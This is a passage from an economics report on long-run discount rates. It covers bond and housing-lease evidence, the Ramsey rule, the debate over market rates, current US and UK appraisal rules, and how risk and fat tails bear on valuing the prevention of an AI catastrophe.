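Farmer and colleagues chose the UK and the US because both have long records and rank among the most stable countries in inflation and growth. An investor in 1900 could not have known which countries would turn out to be stable. German bondholders lost almost everything in the hyperinflation of the early 1920s. Including only countries that stayed stable raises the average real rate, which Masoliver (2018) puts at 2.7% over two centuries for such countries.

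Even the seven-century series leaves out some of lenders' worst losses. Rogoff and colleagues smooth over the inflation of 1916–1923 in Germany, 1937–1939 in Spain, 1943–1945 in Italy and 1944–1947 in Japan because prices in those years are hard to measure. That inflation wiped out much of what lenders had been promised.

Survivorship probably makes the estimates too high, because lenders to Britain or America may have demanded compensation for a default that never came. If they saw a 0.5% chance each year of losing everything, a real yield of 2.2% included about half a point for that risk, and the rate on a safe loan was about 1.7%. This would cancel the half-point correction for surprise inflation in the example above. We have no good way to tell how large either correction should be. The bonds of stable countries are still the best available guide to a safe rate, since the yields of less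 stable ones include even more compensation for default.

### What housing leases imply

Few bonds run beyond thirty years, but some housing contracts last for centuries. In the UK and Singapore, people can buy a home as a *freehold*, which they own forever, or as a *leasehold*, which they own for a fixed term, often between 99 and 999 years. They pay for the whole lease in advance and can resell it. The difference in price between a freehold and a 100-year lease on an identical home is therefore what buyers will pay today to use that home from year 100 onwards.

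*Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel, 2014) compares prices across all housing sales in its datasets for the two countries, adjusting for differences between properties. Leases of 100 years sold for over 10% less than freeholds. If the discount rate exceeds the growth rate of rents by a fixed margin d, the years after a 100-year lease ends make up 1/(1 + d)^100 of a freehold's value. A price gap of 10% implies a margin of 2.3 percentage points, and a larger gap implies a smaller margin. Giglio and colleagues conclude that buyers discount benefits a century away at less than 2.6%.

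The 2.6% figure includes a risk premium. Rents and house prices tend to fall in bad times, when people can least afford the loss, so buyers want a higher return than on a safe asset. The safe rate should therefore be lower, which is consistent with the bond estimates. *Climate Change and Long-Run Discount Rates*, a later paper by Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, finds that housing discount rates fall as the horizon lengthens and reach 2.6% beyond a hundred years.

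Other housing studies find the same direction but different levels. *The Time Value of Housing* (Bracke and colleagues, 2017) used historical sales of leases with up to 99 years left. It found a rate of around 3% at a hundred years before adding rent growth, clearly higher than the estimate from Giglio and colleagues. Researchers at the National University of Singapore used Singapore condominium sales from 1995 to 2015 and found lower rates than earlier work.

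A replication by Silva and Szumilo, *Rates of discount past* (2026), casts more doubt on the UK evidence. They used public records for the same period and places as the original study and confirmed that shorter leases sell at a discount. But the link between lease length and price disappeared when they compared homes within the same building, or homes whose leases had started with the same term. These checks had made no difference in the original study. Buildings with long leases may be better buildings, in which case the price gap would be weak evidence of how buyers value the next century. The 2.6% figure therefore supports the bond estimates less than it seemed to when Farmer and colleagues cited it.

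### From negative yields to 2.9%

Inflation-linked bonds protect buyers from surprise inflation because the government raises the payments in line with prices. Buyers who hold them to maturity therefore know their real return in advance. Ten-year inflation-linked US bonds had negative yields for most of 2020 and all of 2021, at times below −1%. Investors who bought them at those yields knowingly agreed to get back less purchasing power than they lent. So a model of real rates needs to allow for negative values, even if surprise inflation caused many of the negative rates in the historical record.

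Yields have risen a great deal since then. The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, about one percentage point higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). In September, Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) showed from Treasury data that most of this year's rise in ordinary ten-year yields reflects higher real rates, with little change in the compensation for inflation. These data don't show whether expectations about AI have contributed.

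A swing of about four points in five years is hard to reconcile with the model of Farmer and colleagues. With their US parameters, the ten-year real rate averages 2.0% and has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The current yield is about one standard deviation above that average, but the earlier yield of −1% was almost four standard deviations below it. Errors in forecasting inflation cannot explain the swing, since these bonds protect against inflation. Either real rates have a slow-moving component that the model lacks, or the premium investors demand for risk changes over time. Large bond purchases by central banks also pushed yields down in 2020 and 2021.

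The rise in yields fits the prediction by Rogoff and colleagues that unusually low rates would not last. It also fits a shifting-endpoint model in which the long-run rate has moved up again, and five years of yields are too few to distinguish the two.

A ten-year yield reflects what investors expect over the next ten years, including central bank policy, government borrowing and the state of the economy. Most of that may be irrelevant to the rate in 2126. Prices of longer bonds already imply somewhat different rates for later decades. In June 2026, inflation-linked UK bonds yielded slightly less at forty years than at thirty, which implies a rate of roughly 1.4% for years thirty to forty. Pension funds' demand for very long bonds may partly explain the lower yield.

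The current yield's effect on the value of a distant benefit depends on how long that yield lasts. If the US rate is 2.91% for ten years and 2.2% for the next ninety, $100 in a hundred years is worth $10.60 today. If the rate for the first ten years were −1% instead, the $100 would be worth $15.60. But an analyst who applied the ten-year yield to the whole century would have valued the same $100 at about $273 when that yield was −1%, and would value it at $5.70 now. For a benefit only ten years away, the current yield is the relevant market price, and the historical average adds little.

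The table compares the estimates for a payment in year 100. A dash means that the researchers gave no such value.

| Source | Data | Method | Rate in year 100 | Value today of $100 in year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer and colleagues, UK | Bills, bonds and inflation to 2012 | Return to a fixed average, plus a risk premium | 1.7% | $18.50 |
| Farmer and colleagues, US | Bills, bonds and inflation to 2012 | Return to a fixed average, plus a risk premium | 2.2% | $11.30 |
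| Newell and Pizer | US bonds, 1798–1999 | Random walk from 4% | 2% | $5.09 |
| Newell and Pizer | US bonds, 1798–1999 | Mean reversion from 4% | Above 3% | $2.61 |
| Groom and colleagues | US bonds, 1798–1999 | State-space model from 4% | 2.1% | $8.41 |
| Groom and colleagues | US bonds, 1798–1999 | Regime switching from 4% | 4.1% | $1.65 |
| Freeman and colleagues | US bonds and inflation | Linked model of yields and inflation from 4% | 2% to 3% | – |
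| Rogoff and colleagues | Eight countries, 1311–2022 | Return to a falling trend | 1.7 points below today's trend, if it continues | $32 if the trend is at 2% today |
| Giglio and colleagues | UK and Singapore housing | Price gap between leaseholds and freeholds | Below 2.6%, including housing risk | Above $7.70 |
| EconoTimes | US inflation-linked bonds, December 2026 | Ten-year market yield | 2.91%, if it lasted a century | $5.70 |

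## Whether a market rate should govern public decisions

Knowing the long-run bond rate exactly would not settle whether governments should use it as a discount rate. A bond yield is the return lenders accept for waiting, and some economists think it has little bearing on how much a future public benefit should count.

### The Ramsey rule

Instead of looking up a rate, one can build it from assumptions about growth and wellbeing. The usual formula goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who asked in 1928 how much of its income a nation should save:

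discount rate = pure time preference + θ × growth

The second part is the wealth effect, which is growth in consumption per person multiplied by θ (theta). HM Treasury set θ at 1.0, which means that an extra pound does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich. If θ were 1.5, the pound would do about 35% as much good.

Suppose growth is 1.75% a year and θ is 1.5. An extra pound next year would do about 2.6% less good than a pound today, because people will be richer. If the government also gives next year's wellbeing 0.5% less weight, a project has to return about 3.1% a year to justify its cost.

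*Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves 2017), a survey of the debate, sets out the simplifications behind the rule. The rule adds up wellbeing across people and dates, ignores inequality among people alive at the same time, and takes the size of the population at each date as given. Fixing the population is a serious limitation for AI catastrophe, because the rule can compare a pound for people in 2050 with a pound for people in 2100 but puts no value on whether anyone is alive in 2100. That value has to come from elsewhere, such as the VSL for people already living or a view about the worth of future lives.

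The rule also treats growth as certain. In reality people may end up much poorer than they expect, which gives them a reason to save. The extra saving lowers the return on safe assets, so economists subtract a *precautionary term*:

discount rate = pure time preference + θ × growth − precautionary term

Ordinary economic fluctuations barely affect the discount rate. If growth follows a normal distribution, they lower the rate by half of θ² times the variance of growth, or about 0.05 percentage points when θ is 1.5 and growth has a standard deviation of 2 points. Rare disasters have a much larger effect. With the same θ, a 0.7% yearly chance that consumption suddenly falls by 30% lowers the rate by about half a point, because an extra pound would do 70% more good after such a fall. Freeman and Groom recommend a half-point reduction for rare disasters. With pure time preference of 0.5%, growth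 of 1.5% and a θ of 1.25, this gives them a safe rate of 1.875% for the UK.

### What bond yields imply about ethics

One can also use the rule to infer bondholders' pure time preference from a bond rate. With growth of 1.75% and θ at 1.5, the growth term is 2.6%. Subtracting that from the UK bond estimate of 1.7% gives a pure time preference of −0.9%, and subtracting it from the US estimate of 2.2% gives −0.4%. Taken literally, these rates imply that British savers give the wellbeing of people a century from now two and a half times the weight of their own, and American savers one and a half times.

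This is hard to believe, since in the behavioural research Greaves cites, people give less weight to later wellbeing. Safe assets pay less than the simple rule predicts for anyone even slightly impatient, a mismatch economists call the *risk-free rate puzzle*.

The result also depends heavily on the inputs. Freeman and Groom consider growth of 1% to 1.75% and a θ of 1 to 1.5 plausible for the UK. The table omits a precautionary term and uses the bottom of both ranges, the values they recommend, and the top of both ranges.

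| Growth | θ | θ × growth | Pure time preference implied by 1.7% | Implied by 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 1.0 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 1.5% | 1.25 | 1.9% | −0.2% | 0.3% |
| 1.75% | 1.5 | 2.6% | −0.9% | −0.4% |

Adding a half-point precautionary term would raise every figure in the last two columns by the same amount. The bottom row would then be −0.4% and 0.1%, so precaution explains part of the puzzle but perhaps not all.

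Pure time preference is estimated by subtracting everything else from the bond yield, so any error in the other numbers affects the estimate. So do reasons for holding government bonds that have nothing to do with patience. Banks hold them to satisfy regulators, pension funds hold them to match the pensions they have promised, and many investors like them because they are easy to sell. The estimate also depends on which bond is used. The average real three-month rate, about 0.8% in both countries, would imply a pure time preference of −1.8%.

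Safe yields are therefore poor evidence of how much people value later wellbeing, even when the result looks sensible. An economist who dismisses −0.9% as an artefact has no good reason to treat the 1.2% in the top row as evidence of savers' values. The yield can still be a reasonable price for moving money between dates.

### The case for using the market rate

The argument over market rates became heated after Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. Stern discounted later wellbeing by only 0.1% a year, to account for the chance that humanity dies out for reasons unrelated to climate. With growth of 1.3% and a θ of 1, his discount rate was 1.4%. The economist William Nordhaus used about 5%. Preventing $1 million of climate damage in a hundred years is worth $249,000 today at Stern's rate and $7,600 at Nordhaus's. Stern concluded that large, immediate cuts in emissions were worth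 their cost, while Nordhaus favoured a gradual increase in effort. Greaves attributes almost all of this disagreement to the discount rate.

Nordhaus mainly argued that money has other uses. Suppose a project costs $1 million and brings people $2 million in fifty years, a return of 1.4% a year. Over the same period, $1 million in bonds yielding 2.2% would grow to $2.97 million. If the government buys the bonds and gives those people the proceeds, they end up almost $1 million better off than the project would have made them, and nobody today pays any more. Bjørn Lomborg argued along these lines that development projects in poor countries should come before climate policy, because many of them offer higher returns and still lack funding.

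A common discount rate also keeps programmes comparable. An agency with a rate of 1% would approve a project that turns $100 into benefits worth $170 in fifty years, while an agency with a rate of 3% would reject one that turns $100 into $400. By moving the money to the rejected project, the government could give people in fifty years an extra $230 at no cost to anyone now. If AI safety had its own low rate, it could draw money away from pandemic preparedness in the same way, even where preparedness would do more good for the same people at the same date. Freeman and Groom want public bodies to use the same rates unless their projects differ in length or risk.

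Market rates also reflect the choices people make. If savers were willing to wait for a smaller reward, they would lend more and interest rates would fall. On this view, a government that sets a lower rate on ethical grounds overrides its citizens' preferences. Nordhaus accused Stern of taking "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner", and Weitzman called the approach paternalistic. Decades earlier, the economist Stephen Marglin had treated it as axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present citizens.

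These arguments are strong, but they don't all support the same number. Nordhaus cited real returns of about 6%, which investors earn on capital such as factories and company shares. The bond estimates of 1.7% and 2.2% are also market rates, but for much safer investments. Nordhaus pointed out that if the true return were 4%, Stern's figures for growth and θ would imply a pure time preference of 2.7%. The same calculation with the bond estimates gives 0.4% to 0.9%, which is close to what HM Treasury assumes. Choosing a market rate therefore requires first deciding which investment the public project resembles or displaces.

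### The case against

Governments need to compare programmes consistently, which is a reason to use a single discount rate, but any single rate would meet that need. A government that applied 1.4% to every programme would be as consistent as one that applied 6%.

The argument from other uses of money depends on how the money would otherwise be used. Greaves separates two questions: whether a project is better than consuming the money now, and whether it is better than the best alternative investment. If a society saves too little, a project can be better than consumption and still worse than some other investment. Rejecting the project then helps later people only if somebody makes the better investment. Market returns also leave out effects on third parties. A coal plant may earn its owners 6% a year while its pollution costs other people more than that. Greaves calls the assumption that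 private and social returns are equal "wildly implausible".

Bond yields are an odd way to represent the public democratically, because someone with £10 million in savings has far more influence on them than someone with none, and people born in 2080 have no influence at all. A saver who would rather take a holiday at forty than at seventy is choosing within one life, and that choice is not evidence of how much a stranger's life in 2090 should count. The economist Arthur Pigou regarded the state as a trustee for unborn generations as well as for its present citizens. Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit gave another reply to the democratic argument, later taken up by John Broome, that recommendations contribute to democratic debate without overriding anyone, since voters remain free to reject them. This applies to reports like Stern's.

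The deeper objection is that lateness alone is no reason to count wellbeing less. Ramsey, Pigou, Robert Solow and many later economists held this view. A headache in 2126 will hurt as much as a headache today. Cowen supported the point with an example that Greaves retells. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next, and everyone else's would go equally well either way. The later life seems clearly better, because Sarah gains and nobody loses. With any positive pure time preference, however, the earlier, worse life may count for more. At 1.7% a year, a life lived a century later would have to be more than five times as good to count the same.

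Kenneth Arrow defended a positive rate by arguing that people may favour their own children over strangers, so a generation may favour itself over later ones. He also argued that full impartiality would demand too much, because in one plausible calculation it required people to save more than two-thirds of their income for descendants who would be richer than they were. Partha Dasgupta and others replied that a higher θ avoids this result because it reduces the value of making rich descendants richer. Cowen and Parfit argued that later wellbeing can be just as valuable even if nobody has a duty to maximise it.

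Arrow's worry has less force when the benefit is survival, since a rich person loses as much by dying as a poor one. But a version of it returns if the wellbeing of everyone who might ever live counts in full, because a minute cut in the risk of extinction could then justify spending most of today's income. That is a reason to limit what a government may ask of its citizens. A discount rate would be an odd way to impose the limit, because it also lowers the value of projects that cost citizens very little.

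Some economists favour a positive rate because, without one, total wellbeing over an endless future may not be finite. Following Dasgupta, Greaves answers that any positive rate would solve this problem, even one far too small to affect a practical decision. The argument therefore doesn't support a rate of 1.7%.

The gap between Stern's discount rate and market rates has narrowed a great deal for money but is still wide for lives. For money, Nordhaus's method gives a rate within one percentage point of Stern's when applied to safe bonds instead of capital. But growth accounts for 1.3 points of Stern's 1.4%, and that part does not apply to survival. At the remaining 0.1%, a life saved in a hundred years counts about 90% as much as one saved today, compared with 19% at the UK bond rate.

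Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, goes further, proposing to drop social discount rates from the assessment of climate policy. In Tarsney's view, the passage of time is a poor proxy for the things that matter, such as how rich people will be. For catastrophes, it makes sense to adopt at least part of this proposal. An analyst can use a market rate for the costs and state separately how much the survival of later people counts.

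### Investing the money and repaying the future

The argument from other uses of money has a moral version, which one could call the compensation argument. If preventing a harm costs more than investing enough to compensate the victims later, the government should invest and compensate them instead. The victims would be no worse off, and the present generation would save money.

Discounting at a market rate works for some harms. Suppose an AI-assisted attack on payment systems will cost businesses $1 billion in fifty years, and preventing it would cost $400 million today. At a real return of 2.2%, a fund of $337 million would grow to $1 billion by then. The government could set up this fund instead of preventing the attack, repay the businesses in full, and keep the other $63 million. The businesses would have no reason to object, because they would have lost only money.

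But the government must actually set up the fund, and later governments must leave it alone. If the $400 million goes into a tax cut and people spend it, the businesses get nothing. Greaves reports a related distinction by the economists Lawrence Goulder and Roberton Williams. They use the return on capital to test whether the winners from a policy *could* compensate the losers, and the Ramsey rate to test whether the policy raises total wellbeing.

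Invested money cannot compensate anyone after extinction. At 7%, $1 million grows to $868 million in a hundred years, but if no one is alive then, the larger sum is worth no more than the smaller one. If a catastrophe killed a large share of humanity, a fund might help the survivors, but it could not compensate the dead. The fund might also be worth little, since shares and bonds are claims on an economy that may have collapsed. Investing can still make sense if the money later pays for safety work before the danger arrives.

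A defender of the argument could propose paying people for the *risk*, while they are still alive. The VSL already works this way. The report's hypothetical $500 million programme lowers the chance of death for 200 million Americans by one in two million. At a VSL of $11.8 million, each of them would accept $5.90 to go without that protection, or $1.18 billion in all. If the danger is thirty years away, the government could cover those payments by investing $486 million today at a 3% return, which is less than the programme costs. At 2.2% it would need $614 million, so prevention is cheaper. These are the same present values as in the original cost-benefit test, because discounting a VSL gives the present cost of paying people to bear a risk.

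This reply works well for small risks to people who will be alive to take the money. It fails for large risks, because someone who accepts $5.90 for a one-in-two-million chance of death would not accept $5.9 million for a 50% chance of death. It also leaves out everyone who would have been born after the catastrophe. They can't agree to the trade, and if the catastrophe happens, they will never exist to receive a payment. So the compensation argument supports a market rate for damage to property and, less strongly, for small risks to living people, but it gives no reason to discount the value of humanity's survival.

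### What discounting experts recommend

*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed over 200 experts on the overall discount rate for long-term public projects and on its parts: pure time preference, the effect of growing wealth and the real interest rate on safe assets. Weitzman had earlier surveyed 2,160 economists, asking for a single constant rate.

The experts' median recommendation for a risk-free discount rate was 2%, and more than three-quarters of them found that rate acceptable. In the working-paper version, Drupp and colleagues report a mean of 2.27% and a range from 0% to 10%. A payment of $100 in a hundred years is worth $100 today at 0%, $13.80 at 2%, and less than one cent at 10%.

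Most of the experts did not follow the simple Ramsey rule when they recommended a rate, so they may have agreed on 2% for quite different reasons. An expert who starts from bond yields and one who starts from ethics can both arrive at 2% for money and still disagree about how much a life in 2126 should count.

The survey's median lies between the UK and US bond estimates, but it is not fully independent evidence for them, because some experts may have based their answers on what safe bonds paid. The survey does show that a rate near 2% is a mainstream choice for safe benefits, and that 7% is well above what most specialists recommend for them.

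### The rules now in force

US regulators have nevertheless returned to using 7%, alongside 3%. Both rates come from Circular A-4, OMB's guidance to agencies on analysing regulations. The 3% is itself a historical bond yield, about what ten-year Treasury bonds had returned after inflation over the thirty years before OMB wrote the circular in 2003. The bond estimate from Farmer and colleagues is lower partly because it covers a longer period. The circular also lets agencies add a calculation at a lower positive rate when a rule has important effects on later generations.

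*Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* reports that OMB raised the discount rate from 1.7% in its draft to 2% in the final 2023 version. The 2% rate lasted little more than a year, until the White House (2025) issued Executive Order 14192, which ordered a return to the 2003 text. The change is large enough to matter for AI safety. If the hypothetical programme prevents a catastrophe thirty years away, its benefits are worth $651 million at 2%, which exceeds its $500 million cost. At 3% or 7%, the benefits are worth less than the cost.

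The same order requires agencies to remove ten regulations for each new one and to offset the new rule's costs. OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) prescribes only a 7% discount rate for this accounting. Agencies must still separately weigh benefits against costs when they decide whether to issue a rule. The 3% rate also remains in use. The American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026) recorded savings of nearly $1.1 trillion at that rate for a 2026 rule that repealed greenhouse gas standards for vehicles.

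Bond yields set the rate for lease-purchase and cost-effectiveness analysis, which agencies use to find the cheapest way to reach a goal already chosen. The real Treasury rates that OMB forecasts for 2026 run from 1.1% at three years to 2.0% at thirty, and agencies may use the thirty-year rate for longer projects. An agency ordered to secure a government computer network could therefore compare its options using a rate of about 2%. To show that a new regulation on network security was worth having, it would have to use 3% and 7%.

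The UK sets its rates in the Green Book, HM Treasury's manual for appraising public spending. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* of February 2026 used a rate of 3.5% for only the first 30 years, then 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. Since 2018, HM Treasury has limited the calculation to 125 years. The headline rate is now 3%, as Freeman and Groom recommended in June. They also proposed lowering the rate to 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125, with lower rates for projects that work like insurance. Under the February schedule, £100 in a hundred years is worth £5.08 today, compared with £7.78 under the proposed schedule and £18.50 at the UK bond estimate.

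Much of that remaining gap comes from a one-point premium for risk that Freeman and Groom add to a safe rate of 2%. They arrived at the 2% by comparing their Ramsey figure of 1.875% with expert opinion, foreign guidelines and real government bond yields, using the yields of June 2026 rather than a historical average. They regard the discount rate as a judgement about social welfare and use the bond market as a check on it, so a wide gap between the two would be grounds for an early review. For the largest and longest projects, they recommend that analysts model the effects on wellbeing directly rather than rely on any standard schedule. For projects that affect later generations, they want the undiscounted benefits published year by year, so that people can debate fairness separately from the rate.

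## Why preventing a catastrophe is not like holding a safe bond

Freeman and Groom's lower rates for projects that work like insurance suggest a limit to using bond yields as discount rates. A yield of 1.7% or 2.2% reflects the price of a small sum of money that arrives whatever happens. The benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe is far larger, depends on how the world turns out, and is mostly lives saved.

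### Benefits that arrive in good times or bad

Suppose two projects each have an even chance of paying $200 in thirty years. One pays only if the economy has done well by then, the other only if it has done badly. The expected payments are equal, but the second project is worth more, because an extra dollar does more good when people are poor. Financial economists allow for this by adjusting the discount rate:

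discount rate = safe rate + β × risk premium

Beta (β) is the percentage by which a project's benefit rises when total consumption is 1% higher. The risk premium is the extra return investors require on an asset with a β of 1. *The climate beta* (Dietz, Gollier and Kessler, 2018) estimates that US financial markets have had a safe real rate of about 1.6% and a risk premium of about 4.8 percentage points over the last 150 years. A project's discount rate is the safe rate plus β times the risk premium, so a project whose benefits are unrelated to the state of the economy gets a rate of 1.6%, and one with a β of 2 gets 11.2%. A project that works as insurance, with a β of −0.5, gets −0.8%.

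Even the sign of β can be hard to determine. Many economists had assumed that cutting carbon emissions was a form of insurance, paying off most when people are poorest. That is true if the main unknown is how strongly the climate reacts to emissions, because the futures with the worst damage are then also the poorest. In a simple model by Dietz and colleagues, this gives a β of about −19 when damage is 5% of output. But if the main unknown is how fast technology improves, emission cuts pay off most when people are rich, because rapid growth raises both incomes and emissions. The same model then gives a β of about 2, if damage rises with the square of warming.

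Dietz and colleagues weighed the two effects by running 50,000 simulations of a standard climate-economy model with ten uncertain inputs. The growth effect was larger, giving a β of 0.95 for benefits in 2025, 0.85 for 2115 and 0.49 for 2215. This makes emission cuts the opposite of insurance for at least a century.

AI safety has a similar pair of unknowns. If the bigger unknown is how dangerous a given AI system is, the bad futures are the ones in which a catastrophe has wrecked the economy, and β is negative. If the bigger unknown is the speed of AI progress, the futures with the most powerful AI may be both the richest and the most dangerous, which would make β positive. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) links extinction risk to high growth in this way, following the economist Charles Jones. AI agents wrote all of the paper except its preface, and its numbers are assumptions, but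 the numbers are useful as an example.

In that example, an AI breakthrough raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. The parameter θ measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. With Freeman and Groom's θ of 1.25, an extra dollar does 40% less good after the breakthrough if everyone shares equally in the boom, but 43% more good for Chen's typical household. A programme that protects ordinary incomes could therefore count as insurance even while the whole economy is booming.

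If a catastrophe follows an economic boom, the β of preventing it depends on whether many people would survive. If many did, they would be poor, so prevention would act as insurance, with a negative β. Extinction would leave no poor survivors, so the usual reason for a low discount rate would not apply. Preventing extinction would save the lives of people made rich by the boom, who would pay more for their own safety than people today would. A positive β therefore seems more likely for extinction risk from rapid AI progress.

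The value of safety work depends on the size of the risk premium as well as the sign of β. Dietz and colleagues calculate that the swings in consumption in their simulations justify a premium of only 0.2 percentage points, compared with the roughly 5 points that investors have earned. Economists call this gap the *equity premium puzzle*. The table applies both premiums to the hypothetical $500 million programme, with the catastrophe thirty years away, an expected benefit of $1.18 billion and a safe rate of 1.7%.

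| β | Present value with a premium of 4.8 points | With a premium of 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | $1,457 million | $733 million |
| 0 | $712 million | $712 million |
| 1 | $178 million | $671 million |

With the small premium, the programme passes the cost-benefit test whether its β is positive or negative. With the market premium, it passes easily if it acts as insurance, with a negative β, but fails badly if its β is 1. Dietz and colleagues lean towards the market premium because their model leaves out deep uncertainty and rare disasters.

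The bottom row is too pessimistic, though, because it holds the expected benefit fixed. A benefit with a β of 1 grows with the economy, so its expected value in thirty years should be higher than that of a benefit with a β of 0. With consumption growing 2% a year and the premium set by the theoretical formula, Dietz and colleagues find that the larger expected benefit usually outweighs the higher discount rate, so a higher β makes a project more valuable overall. An analyst who raises the discount rate for a positive β therefore has to raise the expected benefits too.

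### Sums too large for market prices

Bond prices and the VSL both come from people's choices about small changes, so scaling them up to a catastrophe soon gives absurd results. At $11.8 million each, the 200 million deaths in the hypothetical catastrophe come to $2,360 trillion. That is more than seventy times what the US economy produces in a year, and nobody could pay it even if the disaster were certain to happen otherwise.

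Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* how this affects a society that faces several threats at once. They measure the benefit of removing a threat as the largest share of consumption that people would give up, now and in the future, to remove it. In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a later date, and each halves consumption. Wellbeing is −1/c at consumption level c, which corresponds to a θ of 2, and there is no discounting.

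If today's consumption is 1 and society does nothing, later consumption is a quarter, and total wellbeing is −1 − 4 = −5. If society averts one catastrophe, later consumption is a half, and wellbeing before paying the cost is −1 − 2 = −3. Giving up 40% of consumption at both dates lowers wellbeing to −3/0.6 = −5, the same as doing nothing, so 40% is the most people would pay to avert either catastrophe. The same method shows they would pay up to 60% to avert both, less than the 80% found by adding the separate figures.

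This can overturn an ordinary cost-benefit test. Suppose averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption and has a benefit of 40%. Averting either one alone passes the test. But once society has committed to averting the first, people would give up only a third of their remaining consumption to avert the second, which is less than 35%. The best choice is to avert one and live with the other, even though they are identical.

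Martin and Pindyck also apply the method to seven threats, none of which is AI: a "mega-virus", climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. With a θ of 2, the amounts people would pay to avert each threat on its own add up to about 46% of consumption, but they would pay only 34% to avert all seven. The best policy averts five and leaves climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With a θ of 4, climate catastrophe is worth averting, while bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes are not. Martin and Pindyck call these inputs speculative, so how easily the rankings change is more important than the rankings themselves.

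A $500 million safety programme is far too small to run into this problem by itself. The ordinary test works for a small project as long as there are not too many others like it. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, a society faces a long list of small threats. Removing each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, but the society should remove only 17 of them if θ is 2, and 9 if θ is 3. The limit would matter for a government considering large programmes against AI, pandemics and nuclear war together.

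Halving the probability of a catastrophe can be worth more than half as much as eliminating it. Under Martin and Pindyck's formula, a society with a θ of 2 that would pay 40% of consumption to remove a threat would pay 25% to halve its probability. The first cuts in a large risk are the most valuable because people have not yet given up much consumption to pay for them.

Reducing one threat can also be worth more when there are others. In the simple example, people would pay 40% to avert one of the two catastrophes, but 33% if it were the only one. The second catastrophe makes people poorer in the future, so they gain more from avoiding a further loss. This effect holds whenever θ is above 1.

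A yearly risk of extinction, by contrast, acts like a higher discount rate. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show that this holds even for people who care about their descendants as much as themselves, and conclude that a greater threat of extinction reduces the incentive to prevent it.

That conclusion is right for a cut of fixed size, but not for removing a threat altogether. Suppose pure time preference is 0.5% and wellbeing is constant. Lowering a yearly extinction risk from 0.2% to 0.1% adds about 24 discounted years of wellbeing, while lowering it from 1% to 0.9% adds only 5, because other dangers would probably cause extinction soon anyway. Removing the whole risk adds 57 years in the first case and 133 in the second. So the paradox applies to a funder who can reduce only one of many extinction threats, but not if AI is most of the danger and safety work could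 remove a large part of it.

### When the worst cases dominate

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the discount rate is not the main issue for some catastrophes. Nobody has data on the most extreme outcomes. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, but people have to estimate its spread from a limited number of observations. Once they allow for errors in that estimate, they get a Student-t distribution. It looks much the same in the middle but has *fat tails*, which means that the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets more extreme.

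If the logarithm of consumption drops by y, an extra dollar does e^(θy) times as much good, while the probability of such a drop shrinks only like a power of y. The dollar's value therefore rises much faster than the probability falls, so its average over all outcomes is infinite. No finite amount of data changes this. Weitzman called this result the *dismal theorem*. Taken literally, it means that people should give up almost everything today to have a little more in the worst future.

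To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption below which people die, and derives it from the value of a statistical life. If a life is worth about a hundred years of consumption and θ is 2, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption. If the survival of civilisation is worth ten times as much per person as a life, the minimum is 0.1%.

The discount rate depends heavily on which of these minimums an analyst chooses, and the analyst can't infer the right one from bond markets. At 1% of today's consumption, an extra dollar does 10,000 times as much good as it does now. Suppose there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that consumption will be that low in a hundred years, and that it otherwise stays at today's level. That chance doubles the expected value of a guaranteed dollar, which lowers a discount rate of 1.7% to about 1.0%. With a minimum of 0.1%, the same chance lowers the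 rate to −2.9%.

William Nordhaus objected that fat tails alone do not produce the dismal theorem. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) presents a simplified version that gives a finite answer with a θ of 2.5 and a moderately fat tail, and an infinite one with a θ of 3.5 and a fatter tail. The theorem also requires the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the probability of a collision, and no society behaves like that.

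Nordhaus also noted that the theorem does not model policies. If no programme can stop the largest asteroids, their severity is irrelevant to how much a government should spend on deflection. Likewise, the possibility of much worse AI accidents does not raise the value of a programme that prevents only moderate ones.

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck also rejects the idea that an extra dollar can be infinitely valuable. If its value is limited, the expected benefit is finite, and a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Weitzman had already conceded that a limit makes the expected benefit finite, but he pointed out that the result then depends on a limit nobody knows how to set and is therefore unreliable.

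Later papers disagreed less. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies, and Weitzman (2011) was more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, points out that people routinely insure against events less than 5% likely, such as car crashes, so a low probability is no reason to ignore an outcome.

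One reply to Weitzman applies poorly to AI. According to Standup Economist's *Climate change fat tails my paper with Gerard Roe*, the ocean warms so slowly that the highest temperatures would take a very long time to arrive, which gives discounting and economic growth more time to reduce their importance. No comparable process is known to delay an AI catastrophe.

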